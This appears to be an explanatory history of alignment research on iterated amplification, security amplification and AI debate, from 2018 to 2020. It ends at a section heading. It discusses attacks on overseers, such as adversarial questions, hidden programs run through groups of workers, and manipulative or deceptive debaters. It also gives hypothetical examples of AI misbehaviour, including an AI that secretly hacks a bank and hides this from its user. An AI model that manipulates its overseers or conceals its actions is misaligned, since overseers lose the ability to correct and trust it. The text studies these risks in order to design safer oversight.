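By April 2018, Christiano had published a second account of security amplification, with a more definite argument. It supposes that every question has a measurable complexity, and that the simplest attack on an individual has complexity kₐ. The group splits each question into simpler ones until it reaches questions of complexity k₀, which are too simple to split further. If k₀ is less than kₐ, these smallest questions are all safe, and the group can break a question of complexity kₐ or more into pieces that are all below kₐ. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Repeatedly building groups out of such groups would make attacks harder still, until none was feasible.

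For this to work, he needed

- a procedure for splitting questions,
- a suitable definition of complexity,
- an argument that every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones,
- an argument that every question below k₀ is safe, and
- an argument that the group is corrigible as long as all its members are.

Meta-execution was the procedure. For the definition of complexity, he imagined someone asking him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about that. Half the time, he would make up a random question, imagine answering it, and choose one of the subquestions that came up on the way. If µ(Q) is the probability that this whole process produces question Q, then the complexity of Q is

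k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that turns up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. If that question is an attack, finding it by drawing questions at random would take about a million draws, so complexity also measures how hard a blind search would be.

### Why a subquestion can be simpler

Suppose that a subquestion Q′ can arise from several parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each parent has N subquestions. One way of drawing Q′ is to decide to pick a subquestion (probability 1/2), draw one of its parents (probability Σµ(Qᵢ)), and then choose Q′ from among the N subquestions (probability 1/N). There are other ways of arriving at Q′ too, so

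µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquestion is certain to be simpler than a given parent if that parent has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. With 16 subquestions, this is 1/32, so someone who saw only the subquestion should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

One of Christiano's examples, "When did event a happen?", could arise as a subquestion of whether a was a cause of the Great Depression, or of whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose there are 64 such parent questions, each with probability µ(Q), and N is 16. Then µ(Q′) is greater than 64µ(Q)/32, or 2µ(Q). The subquestion is more than twice as likely as any of its parents, which makes it at least one bit simpler. With 32 parents, the guaranteed reduction in complexity would be zero. If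 a subquestion repeated the whole original question, it might have just one parent, and the bound would allow it to be up to five bits more complex than that parent.

At one bit per level, getting from 100 bits to 27 would take 73 levels. With 16 subquestions at every level, the last level would contain about 10⁸⁸ questions. That is too many to answer directly, so the plan relies on distillation after each round to keep the amount of work manageable.

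The bound also assumes that the workers can remove whatever makes a question distinctive, but an attacker will presumably write questions whose pieces reveal the original question. Christiano was certain that his definition was not the right one. He hoped for a way of splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions.

### The hundred million questions

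Even with a perfect splitting procedure, the smallest questions have to be safe. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who had been told about every danger anyone could think of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on such a person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same for a number like 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

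William Saunders calculated how little an overseer could read within these limits in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). An overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs can read about ten words of typical English, any string of five lower-case letters, or six pixels of a grey image. With 10³⁰ possible inputs, this rises to 38 words, 20 letters or 24 pixels. Saunders called an overseer under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between fifteen minutes and a day on a question and reads as much as time allows.

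A hundred million questions is few enough to test. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, would produce about two million a year, so a hundred million would take them 50 years. But he suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the time to somewhere between five years and under three weeks. He suggested giving the job to red teams, whose task is to look for weaknesses, and mixing their questions in with those used to collect training data. He said he would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and thought it would probably be possible to strengthen the overseer if they did.

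Nobody appears to have published a record of running this test, so the figure of 10⁸ remains one researcher's intuition. Even if the test found no attacks, some doubt would remain, because 100 million random draws would miss an attack with a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing in each draw about 37 per cent of the time.

### Safe workers in an unsafe group

The last requirement was that a group of corrigible members should itself be corrigible. Christiano described how reasonable-sounding questions could make this fail. A group asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The second question turns the group into a system that pursues its own estimate of what the user values and has no reason to check with the user or accept correction. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested instead asking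 what to do given that this is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for finding out more.

Good intentions and common sense are not enough to avoid this trap, because a worker has to know about it. Christiano thought avoiding it would require theoretical progress on what makes a system incorrigible. He also worried about patterns of behaviour that spread through a group because they are good at spreading, and that might come to pursue goals of their own. In July 2018, *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* still listed as an open question how to make aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour.

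Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a related doubt in May 2018. He compared the group to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, workers who don't understand what the group is doing may have no way to pass on their good intentions. Christiano replied that his argument didn't assume that good parts always make a good whole, and that misalignment has specific causes.

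By then, Eric Langlois had found a more technical problem, arguing that the group as a whole can remain open to attack even when none of the workers is. In March 2018, Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, in a contest called *Prize for probable problems*, and Langlois won $3,000 of it for this argument.

Langlois argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, which means that workers passing messages this way can carry out any computation a computer can. For example, one pointer could hold the computer's memory, and another could record which part to read next. Langlois suspected that any group good enough to answer general questions could also run a program hidden in its input. Each worker would take one harmless step, and the group would produce whatever answer the attacker wanted.

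Something similar happens in computer security with return-oriented programming, where an attacker who can't add code to a machine runs fragments of its existing, legitimate code in a new order. Saunders added that splitting the input into small pieces might even make this kind of attack worse, because a worker who sees only a fragment is less likely to notice that the whole input is a program.

This shows a gap between the two accounts of security amplification. The complexity argument limits what can happen to an individual worker but assumes that safe workers make a safe group. Langlois's argument did not prove that every useful group has this weakness, but Christiano accepted it as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than people might think.

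### An overseer who knows no French

Small questions also limit what people can do, because people can do some things only by taking in a whole input at once. Someone who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but may not know how they do it, so they can't divide the work into steps.

Christiano proposed dividing the translation anyway, so that no worker would see the whole sentence. Workers might ask what a phrase could mean, whether it is an idiom, or which grammatical rule could have produced it. The translation would get worse, and after enough rounds the group might know no French and be able to offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary. Christiano called the result an impoverished overseer, which can respond only to the billion most common questions.

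With so few questions, you could write down a person's answer to each one and consult that table instead of the person. Saunders pointed out that if you don't believe a huge number of lookups in a fixed table could accomplish some task, you shouldn't believe that low-bandwidth overseers could accomplish it either. He concluded that humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, and that the AI would learn from that rather than learning to reason from humans in the usual sense.

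It was unclear whether this would be enough. Christiano called an overseer universal if enough copies, working together, could become arbitrarily smart, even if they lacked particular knowledge. People are presumably universal if you count every question they could put into words in a lifetime. He needed the same to be true of a much smaller set of questions, a "core" from which all other reasoning could be built. He didn't know what was in it. He thought that if amplification worked well, the core was about equally likely to be something researchers understood or something messy that the AI had learned from people.

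Christiano's main evidence was a game inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Christiano had played three rounds of it. Two players argue about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and backs this up with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that workers could classify a picture in the same way, starting from the pixels.

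The game suggests that a claim about a whole picture can rest on claims about tiny parts of it. But both players can see the picture, and they use ordinary eyesight to choose their claims. In meta-execution, nobody sees it, so the group has to find the useful claims some other way. Three informal rounds are also very little evidence.

### Why meta-execution was not enough

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 post. He still found the basic approach plausible, but wrote, without explaining why, that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

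In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, someone, probably the computer scientist Wei Dai, asked for examples of arguments that had changed Christiano's mind. Christiano pointed to an earlier comment by the same person, which had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals. The point was so simple that he felt he should have seen it in advance. He believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

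The comment was most likely about translation, since Christiano credited that example to Wei Dai. That would also explain the note. In 2016, meta-execution was supposed to make a group more secure and also more capable in every respect. A group that can't translate as well as one of its own members falls short of that goal, however many workers it has. The impoverished overseer looks like the lowered goal, because it gives up some human abilities and leaves only the hope of universality.

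Such a group would have to get the missing abilities elsewhere, for instance by consulting human translators or learning from their work. Christiano thought this might be acceptable, because the group could reason about which sources to trust and how to use them. But the sources can contain attacks too, and he accepted that the group would have to weigh the benefit of using them against that risk.

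## The critics' objections, 2018 to 2019

Losing its knowledge of French would matter less if the group stayed cooperative, but Wei Dai, who had supplied the translation example, doubted that it would. In 2018 he argued that being helpful is a skill much like translating, and that cutting tasks into small pieces would damage both.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Wei Dai thought a person's sense of how to be corrigible might work like a translator's knowledge. Translators can use what they know only on the kind of input they learned from, which is whole sentences in context. People apply their sense of corrigibility while they think about what a request means and break it into smaller tasks, so they need to see the request and know something about the user. Once several workers share the job of breaking up the request, none of them sees enough to apply that sense.

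He described what he himself does when he tries to be corrigible. He forms a picture of the user from the available information and what he knows about people, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request as given against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He couldn't explain how he does most of this.

Wei Dai expected a group that reads in fragments to misunderstand ordinary requests too. He thought it would take them too literally, and often pick the wrong meaning without realising there was a choice. Many sentences are ambiguous in ways that only someone with a deep grasp of the language notices. "Can you deal with my mother's flat?" could be a request to clear it after her death or to look after it while she is on holiday.

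Christiano had suggested that the group could get its missing abilities from outside, for instance from human experts. Wei Dai replied that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose the group asks an experienced carer what being helpful involves. If it describes whole situations to her in long messages, one of them may mislead her, and the group will then learn from her corrupted judgement. If it sends her only tiny fragments, she is safe but can't use the unspoken knowledge it wanted from her. To use that knowledge, she has to read as much as she would inside the group. He also wondered what amplification would add, since the early workers could do little except follow literal instructions, and ordinary machine learning could study the same outside sources directly. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he couldn't see how.

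Christiano had no quick answer to the dilemma because, in *Universality and security amplification*, he had claimed only to separate the problem of training the AI from the risk of learning from outsiders. He mainly replied that Wei Dai was asking too much of corrigibility. In one example they discussed, a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought people could train an AI to avoid that kind of deliberate obstruction even if it understood its user poorly.

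His plan had three parts. The AI must reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, researchers must find out whether this makes small errors correct themselves, and the AI must be competent enough for the correction to work. He thought Wei Dai's objection applied mostly to the last part. He hoped for a small core of reasoning that would stay corrigible as it grew, and would gradually get better at understanding users and noticing ambiguity. He did not expect it to be good at these things at first, or even after a few rounds, and thought it would probably have to ask people questions as it improved.

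Wei Dai said that he had seriously misunderstood the word "corrigible", and added a note to his post. But he pointed out that Christiano's 2017 essay had listed helping users clarify their preferences as one mark of a corrigible AI, and that this seemed to require a nearly human understanding of the user. Christiano answered that he had meant the AI should help as well as it can, not that it must meet a fixed standard. He called Wei Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

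This reply makes corrigibility easier to preserve by removing most of the understanding it requires. An AI can then be corrigible and still do terrible things by mistake. Christiano himself gave the example of an AI that runs simulations of suffering minds because it hasn't realised that its user would care about them. When Wei Dai asked about this example, Christiano said that the AI was still trying to do what its user wanted. Wei Dai thought this must stop being true once an error was large enough, and asked how large. Christiano had no formal definition.

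### Translating a sentence in pieces

Christiano tried to show that a group could translate without anyone reading a whole sentence. He proposed turning the text into a description of its meaning, then turning that description into the other language. Wei Dai gave him a subtly ambiguous test sentence about some undisciplined children who can't sit still in class.

The sentence has twenty words, so there are nineteen places to cut it in two. For each cut, the group asks what each part could mean and how plausible each meaning is. One of the cuts falls between the children and what they can't do. The group then asks what every pair of meanings would mean together, whether somebody would be likely to want to say that, and whether there was a more natural way to say it. Each part goes through the same process, and workers can look up how often a construction occurs in a large collection of texts.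 Christiano admitted that the group would have to go much deeper to find the second meaning Wei Dai had in mind.

Wei Dai noticed that this method relies on linguistics. Machine translators learn from pairs of sentences without learning any linguistics, and a model might find linguistics harder to learn than translation. The same problem arises outside language. To predict a property of a molecule, a group that splits up the task might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, whereas an ordinary model could learn to predict the property from examples.

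Christiano accepted the general restriction, since the method fails if the subtasks are much harder to learn than the task. But he didn't think the group had to work through the physics. It could use whatever pattern the ordinary model would have found, even one that nobody can explain. He compared this to a sealed box containing a random circuit of twenty logic gates. If you can see only its inputs and outputs, you eventually have to guess and check.

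That makes the group more competitive, but it brings back some of the opacity that small steps were supposed to remove. Someone would need a separate argument that each unexplained rule was safe. Christiano, who was still working on this, thought the main danger was a rule that pursued goals, and he expected such a rule to have some internal structure that the group could find.

### Bugs in the procedure

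Wei Dai raised the concern in 2019 that even workers who can split up a task may do it badly. He and Christiano were discussing whether to train by reward or by imitation. Training by reward searches for whatever the overseer rates most highly, so it tends to find any weak spot in the overseer. Christiano argued against relying on imitation mostly because an amplified group is hard to imitate. He thought some ways of limiting the search, such as keeping the model close to its first attempt at imitation, were tricky but might help.

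His larger point was that the overseer has to be secure in any case. An AI will have to search through many possible actions for the one with the highest rating to compete with other systems. Amplification also multiplies any searching its individual members do.

Wei Dai thought a search run by the overseer was likely to be safer than one built into training. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many options to consider and how to avoid generating one that triggers a flaw in the rating. In training, the designers have to choose safeguards in advance and apply the same ones to every situation. Christiano answered that he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification.

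Wei Dai had already assumed security amplification and was worried about the flaws that meta-execution itself would introduce. Dividing a task into subtasks is like writing a program, and programmers make mistakes. Suppose a group rates transport plans by asking how much time each new line would save and adding up the answers. Somebody who could take either of two parallel lines is counted twice, even though every worker answers honestly and correctly. This hardly matters for most plans, but a search for the highest rating will soon find a plan that fills the city with parallel lines.

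Christiano's 2016 post offers no defence against such a mistake. He wrote that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, and he set aside those that come from training. A bug in the procedure comes from neither. Smaller questions may even make the bug harder to notice, because nobody sees the whole calculation.

The critics' own discussions show how easily this could happen. Two of Christiano's careful readers misdiagnosed a bug in a two-step procedure after he had told them it was there. He had warned against asking what the user wants and then asking what behaviour is best according to those values. Saunders thought the problem was that the second question might be answered with a better model of the user than the first. Wei Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, so he thought Christiano's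 point must be something else. Christiano replied that the second question was a bad one to ask even with a very good model of the user, though he admitted he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do instead.

Finding a bug after something goes wrong is also difficult. If a customer sends back a bad translation, a neural network can adjust all its connections slightly. Saunders suggested starting from the wrong answer and working back through the subquestions, asking at each stage which reply should have been different. Wei Dai answered that a programmer who debugs translation software can use their own feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense. Workers who see only fragments can't do this. Christiano planned to add the failure to a store of experience for the group to consult, rather than repair the procedure in this way. He would also try to make fewer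 errors than an ordinary system. The plan works only if the procedure for consulting the store is sound.

### People on unfamiliar ground

So far the overseer has been a sensible person who reads too little or plans badly. Wei Dai questioned how sensible people are in the first place, in two short posts of 13 and 16 December 2018. Both appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, where they are listed first on the index page *Human-AI Safety*.

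Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for mistakes. Wei Dai saw no reason to think human values were any different. People learned their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range those values might give more or less random answers.

He imagined someone discovering that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May they turn the game off? Does saving it first help if they never intend to run it again? If two identical copies are running, may they close one? Human instincts didn't develop to deal with such questions. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily safe either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

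These failures could happen without an attacker. A well-meaning AI could give people power so quickly, or change their surroundings so much, that their moral development couldn't keep up. If it tried to find out what they most wanted, it might in effect be searching for adversarial examples. Someone might ask it for a moral argument and get one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. If there were several AIs, some might also manipulate people deliberately. Wei Dai thought the attacker would have the advantage, because an AI can easily measure whether a person has started doing what its owner wants, while it is much harder to measure whether a message was manipulation or useful information.

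When someone asked what the comparison with machine learning added, Wei Dai said it had changed how he thought about human error. He had thought of people as having the equivalent of software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He now thought they probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly almost everywhere around it.

This makes Christiano's proposed test of a hundred million questions less reassuring. The question writers would mostly think of things that people already think about, so they might find no attacks but still have tested very few questions outside the range that people handle sensibly.

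Another participant thought people could use explicit reasoning to notice when their intuitions had stopped working. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but said they can also be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories show that ordinary people can defeat this check without help from AI.

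Christiano largely accepted the basic claim. He doubted that researchers could learn much about solutions from the comparison with machine learning, and he described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about which problems to work on first. He also thought that Wei Dai was combining two problems, because humans in iterated amplification are both overseers, who train the AI to reason corrigibly, and users, who want the trained AI to help them.

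Christiano agreed that making overseers safe was necessary for his plan. Training could make them fail less often, but he thought most of their weaknesses would clearly remain, so the plan had to use people in a way that tolerated those weaknesses. For users, he suggested different measures, including research on how people's values become corrupted, AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and institutions that reduce the pressure on people.

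Wei Dai then asked whether the argument that small errors correct themselves still held if the overseer and the user were different people. Christiano imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The AI would learn to be corrigible to whoever asked the question, but imperfectly, because the engineers' motives are imperfect. He was also less sure than before that corrigibility was the right way to think about what happens inside an amplified group, though he still thought it described the behaviour people should want from the finished AI.

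Wei Dai's two worries about people call for opposite precautions. If people judge well only on a narrow range of familiar inputs, it is safer to show them less. But if much of their judgement works only on whole tasks, showing them less makes their judgement worse. Even for the first worry, showing them less may not be safer, because a ten-word fragment with its context hidden behind pointers is also unfamiliar. The most natural way to keep people within the range they know is to give them ordinary problems in ordinary surroundings, which means letting them read a lot.

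Wei Dai himself suggested that an AI should ultimately answer to idealised people, such as simulated humans living together in a safe and familiar environment. No computer could run such a simulation in practice, so the AI would learn from real people at first and stop relying on them once it could work out what the idealised people would say. Christiano thought that iterated amplification could produce an AI that was corrigible to an idealised person, but the overseers who trained it would still be real people.

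### Well-behaved parts

Yudkowsky's criticism of May 2018 would apply even if every worker behaved perfectly. He used a comparison with the Chinese Room to argue that a worker's good intentions can affect only what that worker understands, and he tried to find a task on which this limit would matter.

He imagined agents that each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method to someone who didn't know calculus. No single agent has time to learn the mathematics, so if the group invents the method anyway, its members must be carrying out a calculation they don't understand, and they can't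 tell whether the result will serve a good or bad purpose.

A group might also become clever by generating many ideas and keeping those its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful search for ideas they approved of would learn to manipulate the members.

Christiano agreed with some of this. He said that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". He likewise told Wei Dai that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. His plan was to start with weak agents that did no harmful search, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any such search, and repeat.

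Wei Dai said that amplification doesn't preserve alignment, but might preserve the combination of alignment and some further property X that nobody had yet identified. Christiano answered that one could look for such a property or change how the agents work together. The argument that each round is as safe as the last is incomplete until someone finds X.

He was more confident about the mathematics. He thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and that experiments could settle the question. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions.

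Yudkowsky also thought that amplification could take a person only as far as that person's own thinking would eventually lead. He compared it to a Go program that gets slightly better if it thinks for longer. You could train a second program to jump straight to the first one's later thoughts, and repeat this many times. But if the first program would eventually stop improving, its successors will too, because they never learn who won. Christiano agreed that amplification is no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit, since he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. He was relying on human thinking to keep improving over a very long time, which Wei Dai doubted it would do on questions far from ordinary experience.

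Distillation raised a further problem. Yudkowsky found Christiano's approach interesting because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A copy that merely looks right to an inspector may contain anything the inspector can't see. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. It is harder to test that such a program does nothing else than to test that it solves the cube.

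Christiano agreed that exact copying was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with some view of the model's internal reasoning, who could tell when an action had a hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. Both problems were unsolved, and he said if either turned out impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

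### How much the overseer should read

Saunders noticed in 2018 that people who discussed iterated amplification often had different overseers in mind. Some imagined the high-bandwidth overseer, who has up to a day to read, and others imagined the low-bandwidth overseer of Christiano's later writing.

A high-bandwidth overseer keeps most of the abilities Wei Dai worried about losing. They can use common sense, understand a request in context and make a reasonable decision without a theory of decision-making. Saunders thought that people could build some version of this with existing methods. The weakness is security, because one corrupted copy can send messages that corrupt others, and the more copies the group uses, the more likely one is to go wrong.

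With a low-bandwidth overseer, researchers would have to do much more before training began. They would need a useful and corrigible way of cutting tasks into tiny pieces, and a definition of corrigibility clear enough to check that method against. They would also have to spell out how to approach unanswered philosophical questions, since workers who read ten words at a time can't rely on their general judgement.

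Saunders warned against combining the attractive parts of both versions. A reader might find the plan plausible because they picture thoughtful people working for a day, and safe because Christiano believed that small inputs could be secure, but each reason supports a different version. After separating the two, Saunders was more nervous about whether the plan would work.

By Saunders's estimates, an overseer who may read any ordinary twenty-word sentence has about 10¹⁶ possible inputs. That is a hundred million times the number Christiano felt fairly safe about, and the ten people he imagined writing test questions would need about five billion years to write that many. Reading one complete sentence, such as the test sentence about the children, therefore takes an overseer well into the range where Christiano didn't know whether attacks would appear.

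Below that limit, Saunders's lookup-table test applies. A group of overseers can do only what enough lookups in a fixed table of human answers could do.

For translation, the table could list what "still" means in a sentence about sitting, but it would have no entry for how a whole sentence sounds to a native speaker. This doesn't prove that a table is inadequate, because computers do everything by combining very simple operations, and a table could supply those too. But then most of the intelligence would be in how the lookups are combined, which someone would have to design or the AI would have to learn.

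Wei Dai asked why one would use people at all in that case, since they would be "human transistors" and a computer could run the same procedure directly. Christiano answered that a procedure might be correct but far too slow to run, and iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He also said that people who see only small inputs can express much more than handwritten rules can. He considered the first reason more important, though it applies equally well if no person is involved. Saunders defended the second by pointing out that explaining to someone how to list the possible meanings of a word takes much less work than writing a dictionary, but Wei Dai replied that dictionaries already exist.

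Saunders still thought high-bandwidth oversight was worth studying. According to him, Christiano considered small inputs the most likely way to make an overseer secure, but thought it might also be possible to leave the overseer insecure and make the final model safe by other methods. A high-bandwidth scheme might also serve as a temporary fallback for limited tasks. And it could provide evidence about low-bandwidth oversight, because if people can't divide up a problem after a day of reading about it, they won't be able to when they can read only ten words. Ought, a research organisation, was planning experiments on how well people could solve problems by dividing them up. If those succeeded, the next step would be to test whether people could also divide the resulting pieces into parts small enough for a low-bandwidth overseer.

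## Debate and the discovery of obfuscated arguments, 2018 to 2020

An overseer can also read a misleading argument in full if somebody equally clever is there to explain what is wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a way of training AI systems based on this idea. Two copies of a system argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that the judge prefers. Irving and his co-authors, all at OpenAI, came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

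Security amplification is meant to keep a dangerous argument away from any single worker. In a debate, the judge sees the argument and depends on the opponent to expose it. This avoids two difficulties of meta-execution. The judge can read whole sentences in context, and so can use the kind of knowledge that Wei Dai thought would be lost when work was split into small pieces. The two debaters are also equally capable, because they are copies of the same system, whereas Christiano's workers had to withstand attackers much cleverer than themselves. But the judge is safe only if the opponent can find the flaw and show it.

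### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. Neither debater is assigned a side, so both may give the same answer. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because a system trained against challenges should open with something it can defend.

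Irving and his co-authors gave the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without listing everything that matters about the two places. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be admitting that her first answer wasn't the best.

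The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting, and they ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. This rose to 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance.

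The debaters couldn't fake pixels, which made honesty easier to defend than it would be in conversation. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liar still succeeded mainly by exploiting a few confusions, such as mistaking a 4 for a 9.

### What a weak judge could settle in theory

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Mathematicians usually use polynomial time to represent a feasible amount of work.

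On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one debater proposes a solution and H checks it, as a person might check a completed sudoku, H can settle the questions in NP. An opponent who can reply takes H further, and so does every extra turn. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can open with a statement x₀ and answer any reply Bob makes, turn after turn, so that H finally decides question q in her favour. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

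Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Bob asks her to divide the total, and she says that there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is right, so Bob challenges the first. She now says that there are three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and he challenges the second figure. She says that one of those two is between 6 and 8 and the other is 9 or 10. After one more challenge she has to name the number. She says 9, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Exposing a false count of the primes below a billion would take about thirty such challenges, and the judge would only have to add and subtract along the way and test one number at the end.

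Bob wins because he always knows which half of Alice's claim is false. He always knows because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors described the result as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn.

Amplification reaches the same class by repeatedly splitting a question instead of playing a game over it. The two schemes make slightly different assumptions about people. In ordinary amplification, a human, or a model that imitates one, has to think of the questions that would expose a lie. In debate, an opponent as capable as the liar thinks of those questions, and the human only has to recognise a good objection.

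### Judges who believe the wrong things

A real judge may not recognise the stronger argument, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and his co-authors worried that Alice could open with a popular falsehood, and that Bob's reply might depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. They suggested finding or training better judges, learning which questions people judge badly, or taking a majority vote among several judges, which will do little against a prejudice that most people share.

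They also considered whether a powerful system could manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. They thought it unlikely that one short sentence could do this. If the attack needs many sentences, the opponent can interrupt and win by pointing out the manipulation. The defence resembles Christiano's limit on what an overseer reads, except that the judge keeps the earlier statements in view.

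Debate might be safe for two reasons. The debaters might never start trying to manipulate anyone, or the game might be robust enough to correct a debater who suddenly does. Irving and his co-authors pointed out that if only the first is true, a large enough lapse could still make the whole scheme fail.

Training a system to be as convincing as possible also sounds much like training it to deceive. Still, the debaters had to remain opponents, because nobody has a measure of honesty to reward, and two debaters rewarded together for seeming honest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

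### Physics questions and lay judges

Language models in 2019 couldn't debate well enough to test any of this, so OpenAI used people instead. Elizabeth Barnes led the work with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem played the AI systems and someone who didn't played the judge. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

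The questions came from *Thinking Physics*. They need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The team avoided questions that even the debaters couldn't explain. They dropped one about slinkies because nobody involved could explain the strange behaviour shown in videos.

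Paid workers recruited online were often careless, so the researchers introduced a short test to find suitable judges. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem themselves.

At first, the debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters. This format didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Debaters often rephrased their best points instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

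Barnes and colleagues structured the debate so that a debater could no longer escape a weak point by changing the subject. In each round, both debaters support their answer with two to four short claims and may object to the other's claims. The next round covers just one disputed claim, and the process repeats. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and smallest dispute.

The judge doesn't know where the mistake is, though, so a debater has to choose which claim to pursue. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. Under the later rules, a debater therefore gives up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because exposing it wins back more than they gave up. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses points and never finds a flaw.

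Another trick was to make several true claims that together gave a false impression. The new structure required the honest debater to challenge one of the claims, even though all of them were true. The researchers added a question to every round about which overall answer the claims supported, so the honest debater could pursue that instead.

They also had to change the scoring for uncertain claims. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99 per cent will look better 98 times out of 100 than one who gives the correct figure. Scoring each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome removes this advantage. Across 100 such claims, the overconfident debater gains about 2 points on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones, compared with the accurate debater.

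### Cross-examination

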